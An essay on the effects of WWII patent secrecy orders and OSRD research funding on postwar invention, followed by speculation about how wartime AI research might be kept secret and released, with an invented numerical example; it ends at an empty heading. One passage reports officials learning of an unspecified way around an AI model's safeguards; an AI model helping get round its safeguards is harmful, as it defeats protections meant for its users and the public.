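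Gross's data allow a rough estimate of the measured loss. They contain 6,353 secret applications that had become patents by 1979. If contractors held 60 to 80 percent of these, other owners held about 1,300 to 2,500. Even if long secrecy had lowered the chance of ever being cited by the full 12.9 percentage points for every patent in this second group, only about 160 to 330 would have gone uncited as a result. This estimate leaves out patents that were cited less often because of secrecy, and any harm to the owners.

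### Companies that left the field

The change in the owners' behaviour lasted longer. Gross studied companies and other owners that had patents before the war and received at least one secrecy order during it. He calculated the share of each owner's wartime applications in each technical field that the patent office had made secret, and compared the owner's patenting before and after the war.

Owners with a higher share of their applications in a field kept secret were more likely to stop patenting in that field. Having all applications kept secret, rather than almost none, was associated with a fall in the chance of filing any patent there of 27 percentage points in 1946–50, 30 points in 1951–55 and about 25 points in 1956–60. Owners with OSRD contracts showed no clear change.

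Small owners, with fewer than 20 prewar patents, had the largest losses, at 67 percentage points in the first five years. By this estimate, a small company with half of its applications in a field under secrecy orders became about 33 percentage points less likely to patent there again. Owners that had worked in a single field before the war were also much more likely to stop patenting. These companies had no other product line to fall back on and often had no government contract.

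Gross doubts that these owners went on inventing without applying for patents, because a switch to trade secrets should have been most common among large companies, which changed least. He suggests that moving research to another subject was expensive and that moving back would have been too. The peacetime secrecy law of 1951 may also have kept some owners away.

The estimates probably exaggerate the effect somewhat. An owner whose only wartime application in a field was made secret counts as 100 percent affected, while an owner with 20 applications and one secrecy order counts as 5 percent affected. Owners with high shares therefore tend to be those that were doing little in the field, and some of them might have left it anyway. Gross compared each owner with its own prewar record, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

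Overall patenting in the most secret technology classes grew quickly before the war, dropped noticeably from 1946 to 1948 and then resumed its earlier growth. Secrecy and the end of wartime research may both have contributed to the drop, and Gross could not separate their effects. In the 2019 version, he reported that the share of patents from newcomers in these classes fell by nearly 10 percent after the war and took until the mid-1950s to recover. He left this result out of the 2022 manuscript, so it deserves less weight than the others.

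### Secret chemicals and Du Pont's catalogues

Secrecy could also keep an invention off the market, especially one that was itself a product. Gross searched five editions of Du Pont's product catalogue for chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patent titles. Secret patents had introduced 45 of these terms, and other patents had introduced 527. The last column shows how many of the 45 would have been listed if they had appeared in the catalogue at the same rate as the 527.

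| Catalogue | Secret terms listed, out of 45 | Number expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 1944 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 1946 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 1949 | 3 | 5.2 |
| 1955–56 | 6 | 6.9 |

The shortage was clear in 1944 and 1946 and had largely disappeared by the mid-1950s. If the terms were independent, a zero like the one in 1944 would occur by chance only about once in 90 tries.

It is less certain that the secrecy orders were responsible. Only 13 of the 45 terms came from Du Pont's own secret patents, and the result comes mainly from other companies' patents. The orders may therefore have done more to stop Du Pont from licensing or selling other people's inventions than its own. Reviewers also chose inventions that mattered to the war, and the armed forces might have taken the whole supply of such chemicals even without an order. Customers may also have found substitutes, in which case the owner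 of the secret lost more than the public did.

### Did the orders keep the secrets?

The orders were meant to hide technology from the enemy, and on the available evidence they did keep it out of print. Gross tracked new words from patent titles in the full text of open patents and in books scanned by Google. Until 1945, words from secret patents became no more common than words from open ones. In 1945, the use of words from secret patents jumped, and stayed higher for at least ten years. In the books, the use of words from patents that reviewers had left open did not jump.

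However, the orders were only one of several controls, and the government also classified its own research. The jump began in 1945, although most of the orders ended only that year, many on 30 November. By then the government had published its own report on radar, which must have put that word into many books regardless of what the Patent Office did. The test also covers only printed material, so it cannot show what spies learned.

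### What patents miss

Patent examiners, not inventors, chose most of the citations in these years, looking for earlier inventions that resembled the new one. A citation therefore shows that somebody later worked on something similar, but not that they had read the earlier patent or learned from it. Citations are good enough for counting related inventions, but they provide little evidence of how knowledge spread.

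Most technical knowledge probably travelled by routes other than patents. Gross cites a 1969 National Academy of Sciences estimate that about 80 percent of the communication researchers relied on was informal, such as conversations, seminars and early drafts. The wartime orders restricted this communication too, since an inventor could not discuss a secret invention with outsiders. That helps explain how the orders could do harm even if few engineers read patents. Because so much knowledge travelled informally, patents also give only a partial view of what the war delayed. A method such as Nichols's chart for designing antenna drives might never appear in a patent, and neither would the years of practice that went into making a good crystal.

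### A test in peacetime

The Patent Office still issues secrecy orders, and 6,471 were in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. De Rassenfosse and colleagues studied 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 whose orders the office later lifted, so they could look for the same kind of loss without the upheaval of a world war.

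The study could not count citations of an invention while it was secret, so it counted citations of the older patents on which the invention had built. Suppose invention B improves on patent A. If B becomes public, other people may take up the same line of work and cite A as well. If B stays secret, the work may stall and A will receive fewer citations. The study compared 505 patents in A's position, where B stayed secret for more than three years, with 1,244 similar patents that had led to open inventions. The two groups had received equal numbers of citations before the secrecy began.

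While B was secret, the older patents received an average of 1.35 fewer citations, a reduction of about 41 percent. A different statistical model gave 29 percent. Orders that lasted less than a year had no effect, as expected, since the patent would not have been published that soon anyway. The matching cannot rule out every other difference between the groups, but if the type of invention explained the drop, citations would probably have fallen under the short orders too.

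This study also provides a comparison missing from the wartime evidence, because it sorted the citations by who made the later invention. Citations fell more among organisations without defence research contracts than among defence contractors, as one would expect given that wartime contractors shared secrets with each other.

The two studies differ on whether the shortfall closed. In the later one, it was slightly larger, at 45 percent, when the count was extended to five years after the secret patent came out. Gross found that the shortfall had mostly closed among patents filed ten years after the original invention, so five years may have been too short to see a recovery.

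## Wartime research spending and the postwar growth of American electronics

After the war, electronics patenting grew most in the places where OSRD had paid for a large share of wartime invention. Published results alone cannot explain this pattern, because a company in Ohio could buy the Radiation Laboratory Series as easily as one in Massachusetts. The wartime contracts also left behind trained people, laboratories and firms, many of which stayed in the places that had received the money.

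### Comparing places and technologies

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts and traced the patents that came from them. They counted 3,137 patents, including those from the atomic bomb project and a few other sources. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

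They divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one technology in one county, and calculated the percentage of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT and Harvard, OSRD funded 216 communications patents, or 45.5 percent of the total. In Essex County, New Jersey, it funded 6.8 percent of communications patents.

For every year from 1931 to 1970, the study estimated how strongly a cluster's patenting depended on its OSRD share:

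log(patents) = β × log(OSRD share) + the cluster's usual level + the national change that year

Heavily and lightly funded clusters grew about equally in the 1930s. The heavily funded clusters pulled ahead during the war. Their lead narrowed when the contracts ended, then widened until 1970.

Gross and Sampat report that doubling a cluster's OSRD share went with 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. They seem to have read β directly as a percentage. In an equation of this form, a β of 0.3 means that doubling the share multiplies patents by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, so the 1970 increase is nearer 23 percent. Their best-known result is that by 1970, relative to prewar levels, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters that had no OSRD patents. For the top quarter of funded clusters, they put the difference at 60 percent.

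Middlesex County, Massachusetts, is the most extreme case. Its communications patenting rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to about the prewar level, and by 1965 was more than ten times that level. These multiples look large partly because the county filed few such patents in the 1930s, but the national result does not depend on Massachusetts or any other single state.

### Would these places have grown anyway?

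OSRD wanted good results quickly, so it gave contracts to places with good scientists, and those places might have done well in electronics without the contracts. The whole measured effect comes from the 5 percent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s.

Gross and Sampat's main answer is that the heavily funded clusters had not been growing faster than the others before 1940. They also argue that OSRD chose projects to win the war and paid little attention to civilian demand. Both points support their case, but the 1930s were Depression years. A county with a strong university could have grown no faster than the others then and still pulled ahead in the 1950s, when the electronics market was expanding. The effect was about twice as large in clusters with a leading university, though still substantial elsewhere.

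The equation also uses a single national adjustment each year for all technologies. OSRD spent heavily on electronics, which was growing in general, so some of that growth could be mistaken for an effect of OSRD. The study reduces this concern with a separate comparison within electrical and electronic technologies, which still found a 40 percent increase in patenting by 1970.

Patenting in the lightly funded clusters declined after the war, and Gross and Sampat suggest that research may have moved from there to the heavily funded ones. Their comparison can't show how much of the growth was new research and how much had only moved, because it measures the gap between clusters, which would widen in either case.

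### Why the study cannot isolate release

The study measures the effect of the whole OSRD programme, including contracts, equipment, experience, and published and unpublished results, so it cannot be used to isolate the contribution of released wartime knowledge. If the Series had raised microwave invention by 10 percent in every county, heavily and lightly funded clusters would have gained equally, and the study, which compares them, would have shown no effect from the release.

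Release could still account for part of the measured gap if experienced people got more out of the books than beginners did. An engineer who had built radar receivers in Cambridge would probably have learned more from *Microwave Receivers* than one who had never seen a waveguide. The study cannot separate this advantage from the effect of the experience itself.

Almost none of the extra postwar patents cited OSRD patents, and most belonged to owners that had produced no OSRD patents. Heavily funded clusters were therefore not growing mainly by improving OSRD's own inventions. But the citations are little evidence of whether the books contributed, because someone who built a timing circuit from *Waveforms* had no particular reason to cite an OSRD patent, and patent examiners chose most of the citations anyway.

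Comparing countries gives better evidence that published text alone was not enough. In the technologies with the most OSRD funding, patenting grew over 50 percent more in the United States after the war than in Britain and France. Among patents filed in the United States, those by Americans grew nearly 80 percent more than those by foreigners. British and French engineers could read the Series too, and Britain had shared in the wartime radar research. However, both countries had suffered far more war damage and had less to spend on new industries.

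Publication did not always make an invention free to use. Many OSRD contracts let the contractor keep the patent rights, so another company could read about a result and still need a licence to use it.

### Who filed the extra patents?

Gross and Sampat sorted companies by the place and technology in which they had patented before. The table gives their estimates as the percentage increase associated with a doubling of the OSRD share, calculated as above.

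| Companies filing in the cluster | 1960–64 | 1965–70 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 12 | 14 |
| Already patenting in the same county and technology | 10 | 13 |
| From the same county, new to the technology | 8 | 7 |
| From the same technology, new to the county | 7 | 3 |
| From another county and another technology | 1 | 0 |
| No earlier patents | 6 | 6 |

The 3 percent for companies new to the county in 1965–70 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but their increase in the early 1960s is. Growth therefore came from established local companies, newcomers and companies that moved in. In a typical cluster, the largest patent owner's share of patents also fell, so places that had depended on one company came to have a wider range of inventors.

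Economists call this kind of growth agglomeration. A place with many skilled workers and specialised suppliers attracts more companies, which attract more workers. Agglomeration could explain how a programme that ended in 1945 was still having an effect 25 years later.

The study's evidence on jobs is weaker. In 1980, counties that had produced OSRD patents relevant to an electrical industry had about 90 percent more employment in that industry than other counties. Gross and Sampat had no comparable prewar employment figures, so they could not check whether the gap existed before the war. Company founding dates show more new firms in the funded counties from the 1940s onward, but the data include only companies that survived until 1980, and the funded counties were already slightly ahead in the 1930s.

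### Did the government simply keep paying?

After OSRD closed, the armed services kept funding research, often in the same places. By 1965–70, a doubling of the OSRD share was associated with about 16 percent more government-funded patents and 17 percent more patents without government funding. Defence accounted for nearly all the growth in government-funded patents.

Gross and Sampat doubt that later government funding caused the growth. The OSRD effect was about the same size in clusters where the government funded many postwar patents and in clusters where it funded few. It also hardly changed when they adjusted for the government's share of postwar patents. But the government could also support a company by buying its products. If a firm developed a microwave tube with its own money and then sold thousands to the Air Force, its patent would count as privately funded. So later federal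 research contracts do not seem to have been essential, but the importance of military purchases is less clear.

OSRD's annual budget grew from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million in 1942–43, according to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022). MIT, Harvard and the California Institute of Technology together received nearly half of OSRD's funding, according to the working paper for *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020).

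During the war, Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia proposed a national science foundation that would spread research money more widely, publish the results and keep the patents in public hands. Vannevar Bush wanted scientists to direct the money to the best researchers. By the time Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, largely as Bush had wanted, the Navy and other agencies had taken over many of OSRD's remaining contracts. In the American Economic Association interview *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), Sampat said that large research programmes tied to particular places can promote innovation and still widen regional inequality. He and Gross were also cautious about drawing lessons for today from such an unusual case.

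### From the Radiation Laboratory to the Research Laboratory of Electronics

MIT began planning a peacetime electronics laboratory in August 1944, a few months before Rabi proposed the books. John Slater, the head of its physics department, imagined one with 60 to 75 people, run jointly by the physicists and the electrical engineers. The Radiation Laboratory's Basic Research Division continued at MIT after the rest closed, at first under OSRD (MIT News dates the change to 1 January 1946). In March the Army, Navy and Air Forces agreed to a joint contract, which also brought surplus radar equipment worth about $1 million, according to MIT News' *Lab's funding stemmed from postwar government contract*.

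The Research Laboratory of Electronics opened on 1 July 1946, in a plywood building that the Radiation Laboratory had used. It started with 17 professors, 27 staff and a group of graduate students who had worked on radar. Twenty-six of its people had been on the Radiation Laboratory's staff. The armed services provided $600,000 a year and MIT added $50,000. MIT Lincoln Laboratory puts the Radiation Laboratory's peak spending at close to $4 million a month, so a year of the new laboratory's military funding would have covered less than five days of its predecessor's spending at that rate. Even so, each year's military funding was more than the Series cost to write.

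The contract supported unclassified research and put no restrictions on publication, so some of what the public gained after 1945 was new work by people with wartime experience and did not have to be declassified. The same joint programme supported laboratories at Harvard and at Columbia, where Lamb and Townes worked. The armed services hoped to keep up with the latest electronics and to have experts to call on in an emergency.

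Some of the laboratory's work was secret, including one of its first large jobs, a Navy missile project called Project Meteor. Students could still often write unclassified theses on general problems that came out of the project. In 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test and the start of the Korean War, the Pentagon asked the laboratory to double its budget and take on more applied military research. Much of this work moved to the new Lincoln Laboratory from 1951, and the older laboratory concentrated on basic research. By the early 1960s it had trained about 300 doctoral students and 600 master's students, and it and Lincoln had given rise to about sixty electronics firms.

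Only a small minority of the wartime staff went there. According to Wikipedia, 6,215 people worked at the Radiation Laboratory at some point. Most of the staff returned to universities, according to Lincoln Laboratory's history. People like Purcell at Harvard and Nichols in industry could explain the theory and also show others how to fix faulty equipment.

Gross and Roche (2024), in *Coordinated R&D Programs and the Creation of New Industries*, also connect organised wartime research with industries that emerged later. They matched the staff of the Radiation Laboratory and Harvard's Radio Research Laboratory to their patents by hand. Using these matches, Gross and Sampat found that former staff had not filed most of the extra postwar patents. Many of the staff were also nearing the end of their careers by 1970. If they caused much of the later growth, they must have done so through the students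 they taught, the companies they started or the employers they attracted.

### The value of organisation

Money and talent only partly explain the American success with radar. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study for the Pentagon's long-range planning office, compared radar research in Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan. Germany had the best technology in the 1930s, but competing agencies ran its programme and shared little information. The German navy never told the air force about its effective early-warning radar. Japan's army and navy developed radar separately, and some of their sets were incompatible.

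The study concluded that large research efforts benefit from central direction, close contact between scientists and users, and help from allies. It also found that excessive secrecy slowed development. Crews on some German ships could not repair their radar because the navy banned instruction manuals on board. Japanese civilian scientists could not board the warships that carried the sets they had designed. In the United States, officials kept British reports on the atomic bomb locked in a safe for months, so American researchers could not make full use of them.

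Four countries are too few to separate the effects of organisation from those of other differences, including supplies of money and materials. But the comparison shows that being at war was not enough to produce rapid progress in electronics. The Radiation Laboratory's free exchange with the British and with American manufacturers looks more important when compared with the German and Japanese programmes.

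The same study claimed that applied research and frequent experiments are more effective than pure research. Its example was the cavity magnetron, which worked before its inventors fully understood it. The claim is reasonable for producing weapons during a war but less convincing as general advice, since Randall and Boot had drawn on Posthumus's published theory.

### What the war displaced

The scientists who worked on radar and other weapons had to leave other work. By the autumn of 1941, before the United States entered the war, OSRD's research had already involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists, according to Gross and Sampat's working paper. Not all of them worked on it full time, but the interruptions to Bloch's work on the neutron and Bell's on semiconductors suggest that much other research stopped.

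Private invention does not seem to have suffered more in the heavily funded clusters than elsewhere. Between 1940 and 1944, patents without government funding followed almost the same trend in clusters with high and low OSRD shares. However, the military draft and the switch to war production affected the whole country, so comparing clusters would not reveal a loss they all shared.

In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his 1945 report to the president, Bush estimated that the war had also kept about 150,000 students from earning bachelor's degrees in science and technology. He expected a shortage of about 17,000 people with advanced degrees by 1955. These people would have taught the next students and done much of the routine work of research, so the effects of their absence would have lasted well beyond the war.

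Bush's larger worry was that wartime science had mostly applied existing knowledge and added little to it. He called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress" and wanted the government to fund it in peacetime. Rabi's estimate of twenty years' progress in five seems to conflict with Bush's view, and in 1946 MIT claimed an advance of 25 years.

All three had something to gain from their claims. Rabi wanted support for the books, MIT was describing its own laboratory, and Bush was asking for a new research agency. Even so, Rabi's figure is not absurd. It means microwave research went four times as fast as usual, while the Radiation Laboratory alone grew from about 15 physicists at its first meeting to nearly 4,000 staff. A fourfold increase in speed would be a small gain for so many more people, although most of the staff were building, testing and supporting equipment.

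Rabi and Bush could both be right, because Rabi was describing a few subjects and Bush was describing science as a whole. If microwave research gained 15 years while four other subjects of the same size each lost five, the total loss would be 20 years, more than the gain, even if Rabi's estimate were exactly correct. Nobody has the real figures needed for this calculation.

Radar equipment, such as the microwave sources that Lamb and Retherford used, helped physicists catch up faster on some of the research that the war had postponed. Lost training was harder to make up. Some students had trained through wartime research, such as the dozen who joined Purdue's germanium project, and the Research Laboratory of Electronics let people with wartime experience work as research associates while they finished their degrees. But many other students had spent the war in the military rather than in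 a laboratory.

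## Would wartime AI research be kept and released after a war?

If a war made research on artificial intelligence (AI) secret, some of the methods would probably become available to outsiders afterwards, but a smaller share than with radar research. Private companies own most of the results and have commercial reasons to keep them secret. Much of the present secrecy also began in peacetime, so it would not necessarily end with the war.

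AI companies produce models and research, and can keep either secret while releasing the other. A model is a trained AI system, such as the one behind a chatbot. Anyone with suitable computers and the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it. Research is knowledge of how to build models, such as a better training method. Customers can use a model without learning how its maker trained it, just as a bomber crew could use a radar set without knowing how to make a magnetron. The Radiation Laboratory Series released research, so its closest equivalent would be publishing methods for building models.

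### What companies keep to themselves

Most secrecy about AI research is commercial. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual survey of what developers disclose, found that companies revealed least about their main models' training data, the computing power used in training, and what happened once people were using the models. They usually published test results on their models' capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for others to repeat the tests.

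Even the companies that let anyone download their models' weights have become less open about training. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models with disclosed training data fell from over 79 percent of downloads of open models in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. Without that information, people who download a model can use it and take it apart, but like the owner of a surplus radar set without its manual, they may not be able to work out how to build a better one.

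In April 2025 it became public that Google DeepMind, one of the leading laboratories, had introduced a tougher internal review of papers and a six-month embargo on some that it considered strategically sensitive. Fortune (2026) reported that the change coincided with a worsening loss of staff to competitors. Of the people who left in the most recent 12 months, 60 percent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, and they probably took some unpublished knowledge with them. Universities and small companies that could not hire such people did not get the papers either.

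Companies may also stop selling their best models. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave clear answers about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and only 20 percent expected a public release. A company could also sell a weaker version and use the full one itself.

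### What the US government restricts

The government's known restrictions mostly concern models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the rule covered even the company's own foreign employees, and the company had to switch both models off for everyone to comply. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which it considered a minor problem.

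Public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days. Rasser (2026) called the legal basis shaky in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The department had used export-control law, but the software never leaves the country when a foreigner sends a question to a model on an American server.

Later in June, OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 model only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI objected to such arrangements as a "long-term default" because they kept the best tools from people who needed them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on Fable 5's expected return.

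President Trump had meanwhile ordered a more regular system. His 2 June order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a classified process for testing how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive the model. The order did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models, but Commerce used a different law to restrict Anthropic ten days later, so a voluntary system does not prevent the government from compelling developers.

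Officials finished the detailed framework by 1 August but did not publish it. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that they had by then classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework itself. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, from three sources, that only participating companies would see the details. Some of the contents leaked, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but did not clearly define either. Open models were exempt, although Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering whether to include them.

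Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the document on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argued for the group that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, with no oversight from Congress. The government agreed in September to a narrower request but then refused to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, it withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework. The grounds, listed in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), included possible "grave damage to national security", although officials had treated the framework as unclassified three months before.

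Outsiders cannot easily check such a system. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it de facto licensing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The article proposed independent assessors from federally funded research centres, with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory among the candidates.

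None of the known restrictions stops a company from publishing a research paper. Outsiders can't rule out such a restriction in the framework, but the published order concerns access to models. As of late 2026, companies decide which methods to publish, while the government has begun to influence who can use the finished models. In a war, the government would probably also have a say in which methods are published.

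### Would a war speed up AI research or slow it down?

The fullest argument that war would slow AI is about chips. An online forum post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, points out that both the United States and China depend on Taiwan for much of their computing power. Fighting would probably destroy many of the factories there, and China could have trouble using any that survived. TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, owes much of its advantage to its engineers and to knowledge that few people hold. Making good radar crystals depended on similar knowledge, and remained partly an art even after the recipes were in print.

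Estimates of the damage vary widely, though they measure different things. The post quotes one forecast that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The United States would still have TSMC's factory in Arizona and whatever Intel could make. AI companies would also keep the chips they had already installed, so research would not stop immediately. But researchers need computing power to test new methods as well as to run finished models, so a shortage would force them to try fewer ideas.

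The post's most useful point for a comparison with radar is that the war might have nothing to do with AI. China could attack or blockade Taiwan before leaders on either side considered advanced AI decisive. AI companies would then lose their chip supply without gaining a wartime research programme. This did not happen with radar, because Britain and the United States funded it as a weapon from the start. The author claimed no expertise on China and described these thoughts as mostly speculation.

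If leaders did come to see AI as decisive during the fighting, according to the post, they would probably attack data centres, start secret government projects like the one that built the atomic bomb, and leave little room for safety research. The post does not estimate how productive the secret projects would be, and it suggests that mutual sabotage could significantly delay advanced AI.

Some participants in the interview study thought a company could speed up its own research by keeping its best models to itself. One of them also called internal use "a big risk factor" because outsiders would have less information. The government already has some of the arrangements a wartime programme would need. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump told the security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to work with industry on security, possibly through joint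 research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the U.S. government should treat the security of leading AI companies as a national responsibility instead of a private business decision. They were not writing about war, but security that keeps methods from foreign spies also tends to keep them from university researchers, and it would be easier to tighten during a war than to loosen afterwards.

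A war could also speed up research by making competitors cooperate, as the American rubber companies did after Pearl Harbor. In 2026 the leading AI companies each pay to discover much of what their competitors already know. If the government gave their researchers clearances and had them share results, it might prevent a lot of duplicated work.

However, a war is unlikely to expand AI research as much as it expanded radar research. The Radiation Laboratory started with a handful of physicists, most of them new to the field, while AI companies already employ thousands of specialists and spend heavily on them. A government could add money, but it could not quickly multiply the number of good researchers, and it might lose some of the present ones. The Radiation Laboratory took in scientists from allied countries, whereas the June directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using two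 of their own company's models.

### How AI differs from radar

The government could publish the Series because it had paid for the research, whereas AI companies mostly pay for their own. If a wartime government merely forbade them to publish, they could choose whether to do so once the ban was lifted, and many would stay silent for the same reasons as before the war. Inventions under patent secrecy orders were usually disclosed after the orders ended, because the inventors had agreed to disclosure in return for a patent when they applied. A company that treats a training method as a trade secret has made no such agreement, and the 1951 law on secret inventions does not require it to publish.

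A government could avoid this problem by funding wartime research under contracts that require later publication. It would have to insist on that requirement at the start, when officials and companies have more urgent worries. Even in 1945, with the rights settled, MIT barely had a publishing contract in place before the laboratory closed.

The end of a war over Taiwan might also be unclear. Japan's surrender gave officials a date from which to plan the release of wartime secrets, but a blockade could end in a truce during which both sides prepared for another war. Officials who expected a second war over Taiwan would have the same reason for strict secrecy that Richard Tolman's committee accepted for atomic research. The restrictions of 2026 show that officials can also impose such limits without a war.

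Delay matters more in AI than it did in wartime electronics because a model can become outdated within months. A microwave receiver from 1945 was still worth describing in 1948, but a model from the first year of a war might have little value after the fourth, except to historians and people studying its faults. DeepMind was willing to publish sensitive papers after a six-month embargo, which suggests that some AI research loses its commercial value quickly too.

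Methods can last much longer than the models built with them. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, was still the basis of the main language models eight years later. A wartime discovery of that importance would be worth releasing even after a long delay, but small adjustments that suited one generation of chips might not be.

Copying a released model's weights costs little, but running a large model takes expensive chips, and training a successor takes many more. After 1945, MIT's new electronics laboratory received surplus radar equipment as well as money. A comparable release of AI research would need to include time on government computers, especially if the war had destroyed Taiwan's chip factories.

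Weights are also hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. The officers who cleared the Series could approve a chapter on receivers and remove one on radar camouflage. A model that finds flaws in software can help people repair the software or attack it, and anyone with the weights can try to remove the safeguards. Congress restricted research on atomic power for a similar reason. Research papers are easier to separate, since officials could publish a more efficient way of training models while withholding a method designed for cyberattacks. The general method would still help an enemy train better models of every kind, though.

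### The case for a release

One argument for release would be stronger for AI than it was for radar. AI companies are already fairly secretive about their research in peacetime, so a war might bring out methods that they would otherwise have kept secret. Something similar happened with semiconductors, when Purdue's secret wartime research reached the public sooner than some of Bell Laboratories' prewar work. If the government paid for AI research and pooled the companies' knowledge, a postwar president could order its release, as Truman did for wartime research in 1945.

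AI also has wide civilian uses, and after 1945 civilian usefulness was a better guide to which research was released than military value. Hospitals, engineers and scientists would press for access to better methods. Officials might also want the knowledge to spread for military reasons, as some did with radar in 1945.

These arguments make a partial release plausible, but they do not make it likely that AI would repeat the pattern of the Series, because much would depend on decisions a government had little reason to make during the war. It would have to pay for the research, secure the right to publish it and keep the authors together long enough to write it up. Officials would most likely release older, general methods and withhold recent ones, along with the weights of the most capable models. Companies would then build products on the rest without explaining them.

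### An invented example

A numerical example can help separate the effects of secrecy and release. All its numbers are invented, and it assumes every advance is equally important.

Suppose that open research in peacetime would produce 40 advances in four years, or 10 a year. War divides the researchers into insiders, who have security clearances, and outsiders. In the same four years the insiders make 32 advances and the outsiders make 12. Six of the outsiders' advances repeat ones that the insiders have made in secret. Insiders can read everything that outsiders publish, so they know:

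32 + 12 − 6 = 38 advances

Outsiders know only their own 12. The other 26 are secret. If the government releases three quarters of these when the war ends, outsiders know:

12 + (0.75 × 26) = 31.5 advances

At the peacetime rate, an advance takes 1.2 months. The insiders end the war two advances short of the peacetime total, so they are about 2 months behind where everyone would have been without the war. The outsiders are about 34 months behind before the release and about 10 months after it.

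The table varies the number of advances the insiders make and the share the government releases. The outsiders always make 12 advances, six of them repeats.

| Insiders make | Share released | Insiders know | Outsiders know after release | Insiders against peacetime | Outsiders against peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | None | 38 | 12 | 2 months behind | 34 months behind |
| 32 | Half | 38 | 25 | 2 months behind | 18 months behind |
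| 32 | Three quarters | 38 | 31.5 | 2 months behind | 10 months behind |
| 32 | All | 38 | 38 | 2 months behind | 2 months behind |
| 20 | Three quarters | 26 | 22.5 | 17 months behind | 21 months behind |
| 44 | Three quarters | 50 | 40.5 | 12 months ahead | About level |

If three quarters of the advances were released, insiders would have to make about 43 for outsiders to catch up with where they would have been in peacetime. That is more than the whole field would have made without a war, and a smaller group would have to make them. This may have happened in microwaves, where the war brought thousands of staff into a small field. It seems much less likely in AI, which already has the researchers and the money.

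A severe chip shortage could produce a result like the row in which insiders make only 20 advances. Insiders would then be well behind the peacetime path, and even a complete release could not bring anyone else up to it. In the most favourable row, insiders gain 12 months. A 20-month setback in chipmaking would not delay AI research by exactly 20 months, but it could easily cancel a 12-month gain.

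Suppose an advanced system becomes possible once somebody knows 36 advances. In peacetime that would happen in about month 43. If insiders make 32 advances at a steady rate, and outsiders also publish theirs steadily, the insiders reach 36 in about month 45, whether the government later releases everything or nothing. If the insiders make 44 advances, they reach 36 in about month 35.

How soon outsiders can follow depends on how much of the secret work is released. If they return to the peacetime rate of 10 new advances a year when the war ends in month 48, outsiders who receive three quarters of the secret work reach 36 advances in about month 53. Without any of it, they get there in about month 77, more than two and a half years after the insiders. A government that cared only about having the system first would therefore gain nothing from releasing its research, and might prefer to keep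 its lead.

The example optimistically assumes that the research is released the day the war ends. The technical volumes of the Series came out between about one and six years after the laboratory closed. With a two-year delay, outsiders working at the peacetime rate would make 20 more advances before the release, many of them repeating secret ones.

It also matters which quarter of the advances the government withholds. If the insiders work at a steady rate, about a quarter of their advances will come in the last year of a four-year war. Withholding only that year's work would leave outsiders with a complete, usable set of older methods. If officials instead withheld the most important quarter, some of the released methods might be useless without the missing ones.

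However, the comparison with open research overstates the loss from wartime secrecy, because AI companies don't publish everything in peacetime. If they kept a quarter of the 40 advances secret, outsiders would know 30 after four years of peace, slightly fewer than the 31.5 they would know after the war and the release. But they would know only 12 during the war. A release can therefore leave the public knowing more than it would have learned from companies in peacetime, even though most people had much less to work with during the war.

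The example has only one group of insiders. In a war between the United States and China, each side would have its own, and neither could read the other's results. The two groups would duplicate much of each other's work, and even the winner might never learn what the other side had found.

### Could outsiders rediscover the missing methods?

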